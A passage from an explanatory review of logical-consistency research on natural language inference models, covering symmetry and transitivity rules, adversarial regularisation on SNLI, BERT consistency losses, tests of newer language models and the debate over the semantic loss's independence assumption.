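R2 holds on the strict reading, where "a contradicts b" means that no possible situation makes both true, because the order of the two doesn't matter. Existential import also requires the premise to be possible. Reversing the pair makes b the premise, so R2 then holds only if b is possible too. On the strict reading, R3 can fail only when a is impossible. If a entails b and b contradicts a, every situation with a also has b, but none has both, so no situation has a. R4 fails under existential import because an impossible a paired with a possible b counts as neutral, yet b contradicts a.

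If every sentence describes a possible situation, all five rules hold on both of these readings. SNLI's premises describe possible situations because they are captions of real photographs, and most of its hypotheses presumably do too. But the sentences the adversary edits can describe impossible ones. If the middle-aged young woman appeared as X₂ in R2, a model could label the two orders differently and still be right under existential import.

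Blanck and colleagues then tested which reading a trained model follows. They used a model based on RoBERTa, a pretrained language network, and looked at test pairs that it had labelled correctly. They made new pairs by reversing these or by linking pairs that shared a sentence, and used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to generate some of the sentences. The model's labels followed R3 in 97.6% of cases, R4 in 91.3% and R5 in 96.8%. The rate for R2 was much lower. Of 3,023 contradictions, the model labelled 79.5% as contradictions after reversal, 20.1% as neutral and 0.4% as entailment. The 79.5% rose to 87.3% when the data added to the training set was generated by Llama 3.3 instead of DeepSeek-R1.

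Blanck and colleagues conclude that existential import fits the model better. Under existential import, a contradiction only guarantees that the reversed pair is not an entailment, and this was true 99.6% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because existential import allows two labels after reversal and the strict reading allows only one. Existential import also permits a neutral label after reversal only if the hypothesis is impossible. They read 50 of the pairs that became neutral and mention no impossible hypotheses.

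A more common problem was the word "the". In 25 of the 50 pairs, reversing the sentences put a phrase such as "the man" before the "a man" it referred back to. "A man plays guitar" followed by "The man is asleep" is a contradiction, but in the opposite order, "a man" could be somebody else. Only 8 of 50 pairs that remained contradictions had this feature. At least some of the apparent violations of R2 are therefore reasonable answers, because swapping the sentences changed the meaning of the question.

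SNLI's contradictions rest on a wider assumption of the same kind. Workers were given a photo's caption, without the photo, and asked to write another caption that was "definitely a false description of the photo", so both sentences are about the same scene. Minervini and Riedel print a pair labelled as a contradiction in which a man in a suit walks through a train station and two boys ride a skateboard. Both things can happen at the same time, even in the same station. They conflict only if each sentence is a reasonably complete description of the same photo. In either order, the pair is contradictory under this assumption and neutral without it, so a model that treats both orders alike satisfies R2 either way. The assumption isn't stated anywhere in the training data, so a model could easily apply it to familiar pairs but not to reversed ones.

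Even R5, which holds on every reading, does not always match human judgements. For the 2026 study, two of its authors labelled 20 pairs, each built by chaining two labelled pairs together, and agreed on a label that the logic ruled out for 5 of them. In one, a man was getting his feet wet in front of a wall, and the chain implied that he was outdoors, but they chose neutral. People accept a hypothesis as "definitely true" when it is only very likely, and this uncertainty adds up along a chain.

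### Do newer models still break the rules?

Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, tested four newer NLI models trained by other developers. Their method resembles the one-word edits of 2018 but does not search for the worst case. They replaced a word in each hypothesis with its antonym, then compared the original and edited hypotheses in both orders. They kept the edit if the model gave entailment both times or contradiction both times, and then checked the original premise against the edited hypothesis.

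On SNLI sentences, the four models broke R5 in 5% to 19% of the cases where its body held. They did worse on the related rule that if a entails b and b contradicts c, then a contradicts c. BERT broke this rule about 46% of the time in Li and colleagues' 2019 tests. The four newer models broke it in 15% to 29% of cases on SNLI and 26% to 35% on MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text. One model labelled a premise about possible future regulation as entailing "Regulation is a possibility for the future", and labelled that sentence as contradicting "Regulation is a possibility for the past". But it labelled the premise as entailing the sentence about the past, rather than contradicting it.

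These models were all specialised classifiers. For chatbots, *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (2023) reported frequent inconsistencies from ChatGPT and GPT-4 in tests that included symmetry and transitivity. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), de Paiva, Gao and colleagues tested R1 and R2 on sentences from research papers in category theory, a branch of mathematics. R1 failed in only 3 of 2,312 attempts. In one failure, the model's answer described the premise and hypothesis as identical but concluded that neither entailed the other.

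R2 did worse, with 49 contradictions that were not symmetric. The paper gives the total as 495, from "5 times 93" pairs, but 5 × 93 is 465. The rate is about one in ten with either total. Mathematical statements don't depend on a shared photograph, so these failures are harder to excuse by appealing to the scene. But human annotators are not a perfect standard. According to de Paiva and colleagues, the people who labelled SICK, an earlier dataset, did worse on symmetry. The chatbots in the mathematical study, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, were well behind the best models of 2026.

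Tests of newer models have mostly checked other kinds of consistency. Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *LGMT*, gave six models sets of premises with a conclusion, then reworded each problem without changing its logic. The models changed their answers in 21% to 29% of 3,091 cases, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet at the low end and GPT-5.2 at 27%. A language model translated the reworded logic into English, so some changed answers may reflect clumsy or faulty translations. However, an audit in the companion paper by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), also titled *LGMT*, suggested that false alarms were rare.

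Language models still make mistakes on negation, as DAM did in 2018. In Gu and Chen's tests, GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning got every version right for only 50% of the questions built on nested negations. High reasoning effort raised this to 94%, but cut the figure for questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, because the model kept answering that valid conclusions could not be determined.

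The measured rate of changed answers depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most consistent model in Gu and Chen's tests, changed its answer in 22% of Zhou and colleagues' cases. Zhou and colleagues' problems were much harder for o4-mini, which answered 69% of the original versions correctly, compared with 98.6% in Gu and Chen's set.

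## Did training on the violations make the models more robust?

After DAM, ESIM and cBiLSTM had been trained normally, Minervini and Riedel trained each for another 10 epochs (passes through the training data) with adversarial regularisation. They generated new violations for every batch of labelled pairs and tried four weights for the inconsistency loss, from 0.0001 to 0.1.

The retrained models broke the rules much less often on the SNLI test set. Minervini and Riedel call the reduction "drastic" but show it only in charts, without printing the new rates. A model could obey R2, R3 and R4 by never answering "contradiction", but about a third of SNLI's pairs are contradictions, so its accuracy would have collapsed. Instead, accuracy rose slightly:

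| Test accuracy (%) | SNLI before | SNLI after | MultiNLI before | MultiNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 80.99 | 81.12 | 63.95 | 66.68 |
| DAM | 86.29 | 86.43 | 73.28 | 73.51 |
| ESIM | 87.25 | 87.55 | 75.22 | 75.80 |

SNLI's test set has about 10,000 pairs, so the gains there amount to 13 to 30 more correct answers. Minervini and Riedel accept that the improvement may not be significant.

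Even these small gains may not come from the rules. The paper compares models before and after retraining, which added 10 epochs. It describes the unregularised DAM as having a rule weight of zero, which could mean that this model had the extra epochs too, but it reports no such run. When Li and colleagues included this control in their 2019 study, fine-tuning BERT a second time without rules raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 90.3% on SNLI and from 83.5% to 84.0% on MultiNLI. Only cBiLSTM's gain of 2.73 points on MultiNLI is clearly larger than those increases.

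### Nine test sets built from clashing answers

The more striking results come from nine further test sets. For each of the three original models, Minervini and Riedel scored every pair in SNLI's test set by its total inconsistency loss under R1 to R4, counting both orders. They kept the 100, 500 or 1,000 highest-scoring pairs, added the reversal of each pair and labelled the reversals by hand. They call these sets adversarial, but the sets contain none of the edited sentences that the search produced.

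The table gives accuracy on the three smallest sets, before and after retraining.

| Model tested | Set chosen with DAM | Set chosen with ESIM | Set chosen with cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 47.4 → 83.3 | 55.7 → 71.4 | 81.5 → 93.0 |
| ESIM | 72.4 → 89.1 | 52.1 → 78.1 | 87.0 → 96.5 |
| cBiLSTM | 56.3 → 85.4 | 47.9 → 74.0 | 51.5 → 92.5 |

The paper's abstract advertises a relative improvement of up to 79.6%. That figure is cBiLSTM's rise from 51.5% to 92.5% on its own set, since 92.5 is 1.796 times 51.5. The two percentages fit 103 and 185 correct answers out of 200. DAM's rise on its own set, from 47.4% to 83.3%, is a relative gain of 75.8%. (Scores on the sets chosen with DAM and ESIM fit 192 items rather than 200, so a few pairs seem to have dropped out.)

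The starting scores are near 50% largely because of how the pairs were selected. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the set-up. If a model labels a pair as contradictory in only one order, and the correct labels obey R2, at least one of its two labels is wrong. The model used to select such pairs therefore cannot score above 50% on them, however accurate it is elsewhere.

The limit is approximate, and cBiLSTM and ESIM both start slightly above it. R1 could be one reason. A pair's score rises when a model fails to predict that a sentence entails itself, but the test sets don't include that prediction, so a pair can be selected even if the model's two tested answers don't conflict. The labels may also sometimes break R2, because a crowd worker labelled one order of the sentences and the other was labelled by hand, and the two labels need not agree.

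The larger sets support this explanation. ESIM gave clashing answers on about 7.5% of SNLI's training pairs. At that rate the test set would contain only about 750 clashes, too few to fill ESIM's 1,000-pair set. ESIM starts at 60.8% on that set, higher than DAM (51.7%) and cBiLSTM (53.2%), which clash often enough to fill theirs.

### What the improvement means

A model can remove a clash by changing the right answer instead of the wrong one, so removing clashes does not guarantee a better score. If it changed each equally often, accuracy would stay near 50%. cBiLSTM's accuracy rose to 92.5%, so it mostly changed the wrong answers. The ordinary loss probably helped, because it kept training the models on pairs in their original order, so their answers on the reversed pairs could change more easily.

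Some of the rise would probably have happened without rules, though. The set chosen with cBiLSTM contains that model's mistakes, so a model that makes different ones does better on it. DAM and ESIM already scored 81.5% and 87.0% on it before any training with rules. Another 10 epochs of ordinary training would also have changed which pairs cBiLSTM got wrong, but nobody measured by how much.

Results on sets chosen with a different model are better evidence, because those sets don't start from the tested model's own violations. On the pairs chosen with DAM, for example, cBiLSTM scored 56.3% before retraining and 85.4% after. The retrained model did better in all 18 such comparisons across the nine sets, by 6 to 29 points. The selection still has some influence because the models share many mistakes. Unregularised cBiLSTM, for instance, did worse than ESIM on the pairs chosen with ESIM. But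 a consistent gain across three architectures is hard to explain by selection alone.

The models became more robust to violations of four rules, on photo captions like those they were trained on. Half of every test set consists of reversed pairs, which the rules mainly concern and ordinary SNLI training never includes. The sets don't test R5, or whether the models cope better with paraphrases, misleading extra text or spelling mistakes. The paper also reports no accuracy on newly edited sentences, so it is unclear whether a new search would have found violations just as easily after training.

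### Training without an adversary

Li and colleagues obtained a similar effect without searching for violations. They fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI, then fine-tuned it again with losses for symmetry and transitivity. Their symmetry loss compares the logarithms of the two contradiction probabilities:

symmetry loss = |log con(a, b) − log con(b, a)|

The symmetry loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.02 against 0.002 gives the same loss as 0.9 against 0.09. Minervini and Riedel's loss would be 0.018 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. The model can therefore learn from a pair even if its labels already agree. In the first epoch, about 98% of the randomly paired captions produced a positive symmetry loss, but only 7% of caption triples produced a positive transitivity loss.

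They added the extra data in stages: reversed copies of the labelled pairs, then 100,000 pairs of captions on the same topic, then 100,000 triples. They measured violations on a separate set of 100,000 caption pairs. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Training | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry violation rate | Violations as share of all pairs | Pairs called contradictory in at least one order |
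|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned twice, no rules | 90.3% | 84.0% | 59.7% | 19.3% | about 32% |
| With reversed pairs | 90.3% | 84.1% | 28.1% | 6.2% | about 22% |
| Plus caption pairs | 90.5% | 84.3% | 26.8% | 1.4% | about 5% |
| Plus caption triples | 90.2% | 84.2% | 25.5% | 1.1% | about 4% |

BERT's 60% isn't directly comparable with the 10% to 46% that the 2018 models scored on R2, because the measurements differ in two ways. The 2018 pairs came from the models' own training data, while BERT was judging unfamiliar pairs of captions. Li and colleagues also count a violation whenever the model calls a pair contradictory in only one order, whichever order that is, while the 2018 rates start only from contradictions in the original order. In the one run for which Li and colleagues print every prediction, the model called 26,803 pairs contradictory in at least one order and 16,091 of those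 in one order only, which gives 60%. The 2018 method gives 43% for the same run. Under Li and colleagues' method, the 2018 rates would be 20% for ESIM, 33% for DAM and 60% for cBiLSTM.

In the same run, training with all three kinds of extra data cut the violation rate from 60% to 24%. Out of 100,000 pairs, the model labelled 73,425 neutral in both orders, up from 39,231, and 4,025 contradictory in both orders, down from 10,712. Much of the improvement came from labelling fewer pairs contradictory, which satisfies the rule trivially.

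Violations and predicted contradictions fell mostly at different stages. Training on reversed copies of labelled pairs halved the violation rate, but the model still called many captions contradictory. Adding random caption pairs barely changed the violation rate, but the model then predicted contradictions about a quarter as often.

Li and colleagues expected more neutral answers because most pairs of unrelated captions are neutral in the ordinary sense. But nobody labelled these pairs, and many would be contradictions under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same photo. Li and colleagues acknowledge that without any labelled data, the symmetry and transitivity losses can push every answer to neutral, and that heavier weights on these losses reduced accuracy on the development set.

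Transitivity shows the same pattern. For the rule that entailment followed by contradiction gives contradiction, training cut violations from 1.8% of all triples to 0.2%, mostly because the body of the rule held for about 0.4% of triples instead of about 3.6%. When the body did hold, the model broke the rule almost as often as before, 46.5% of the time compared with 49.6%. The rate for R5 also hardly changed, falling from 16.0% to 15.1%.

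We can't tell from either paper whether searching for the worst violations is worth the extra work, because Li and colleagues did not try an adversary, and Minervini and Riedel did not try training on reversed pairs without one.

### Consistency and correctness

Accuracy and consistency also diverge in language models that had no rule training. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) split the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI test pairs into "atoms", single facts that each hypothesis implies. For example, "Two men cut grass by hand" implies that there are two people and that they are men. If the premise entails the hypothesis, it should entail every atom. Srikanth and Rudinger compared six models' answers about the atoms with their answers about the full hypotheses.

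GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate of the six, at 89.8%, but its answers were consistent for only 84.0% of the pairs. GPT-4o was slightly less accurate, at 88.5%, and more consistent, at 87.9%. Inconsistency was a useful warning of error. Llama 3 8B, for example, was consistent on 88% of the pairs it labelled correctly and 41% of those it got wrong. But building the overall label from the atoms, which guarantees consistency, made every model less accurate, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 81.9%.

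One rule in this test is doubtful. It requires a contradicted hypothesis to have at least one contradicted atom, but "exactly one of the lights is on" contradicts "the red and green lights are on" without contradicting either atom. Some of the measured inconsistency could therefore be correct reasoning.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) later described a different problem with training on rules in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. The semantic loss, a popular alternative to the inconsistency loss, pushes models towards overconfidence. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds, and systems usually calculate that probability as if the model's outputs were independent. Suppose a traffic light can't be red and green at once. With independent outputs, the loss reaches zero only if the model is certain that one particular light is off,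 even when the picture gives no evidence about which.

This criticism largely misses the 2018 method. For R3, the inconsistency loss works out as

max(0, ent(a, b) + con(b, a) − 1)

which is the Łukasiewicz version of "not both". An appendix to the 2024 paper exempts that version from the bias, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 already give a loss of zero. R2 is also satisfied whenever the two contradiction probabilities are equal, whatever their value.

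The 2018 loss can be zero even when the model's labels break a rule. Suppose a model gives entailment, contradiction and neutral the probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 for a pair of sentences in one order, and 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 in the other. The losses for R2, R3 and R4 are all zero, but the model labels the first order entailment and the second contradiction, which breaks R3.

Researchers still dispute how much the independence assumption matters. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) argue that the 2024 analysis used only examples that satisfy the rule, whereas the original semantic loss also uses examples that break it. Using both kinds, they found no such bias in a traffic-light experiment. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) replied that this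 experiment was too easy because it offered no way to satisfy the rule for the wrong reasons.

In their own experiment, a network saw two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and learned only from whether the digits differed. All 20 runs mastered the task, but in 11 of them the network read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, which still satisfied the rule perfectly. In NLI, labelled sentence pairs prevent a complete swap like this, but they constrain the model less on unlabelled captions, where BERT drifted towards neutral.

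### Consistency training for language models

Work since 2018 has mostly kept the extra loss but dropped the adversary. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a 2020 method by Asai and Hajishirzi that adds answers implied by symmetry and transitivity to a question-answering model's training data and also penalises the model for inconsistent answers.

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025), Calanzone, Teso and Vergari used the semantic loss to fine-tune language models on a limited set of facts and rules. The models became more consistent than earlier baselines, and the effect extended to unseen facts that were similar in meaning. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) reports tests of the same approach on Macaw, a question-answering model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the known facts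 worked badly in those tests because only about 10% of the facts were true and the model tended to answer "false" to everything.

The semantic loss kept its advantage when training also included a small share of the implied facts, about 5% to 10% of the dataset. When training included more implied facts, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well on the remaining ones. So deducing facts and adding them to the data is a serious alternative to a rule loss, as it was for KALE on FB122. REPAIR, a 2025 method described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), also changes the training data. It combines noisy pairwise comparisons into a ranking, which makes them transitive, and then fine-tunes a model on the corrected comparisons.

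Rule losses still do little for ordinary accuracy. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested the semantic loss on 18 tasks, using rules that language models had translated into logic. When the translation was right, the average change in F1 score was between 0 and 0.02. The gains came mostly in tightly constrained tasks such as sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. The rules of sudoku exclude nearly every wrong answer, whereas R2 excludes very few.

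Some recent models become more consistent simply by reasoning for longer. In Gu and Chen's tests, high reasoning effort led GPT-5.4-mini to answer all five versions correctly for 85.4% of questions, up from 60.3%, although its accuracy on the original questions fell by about three points. Asking it to think step by step without the higher setting raised the share only to 61.7%.
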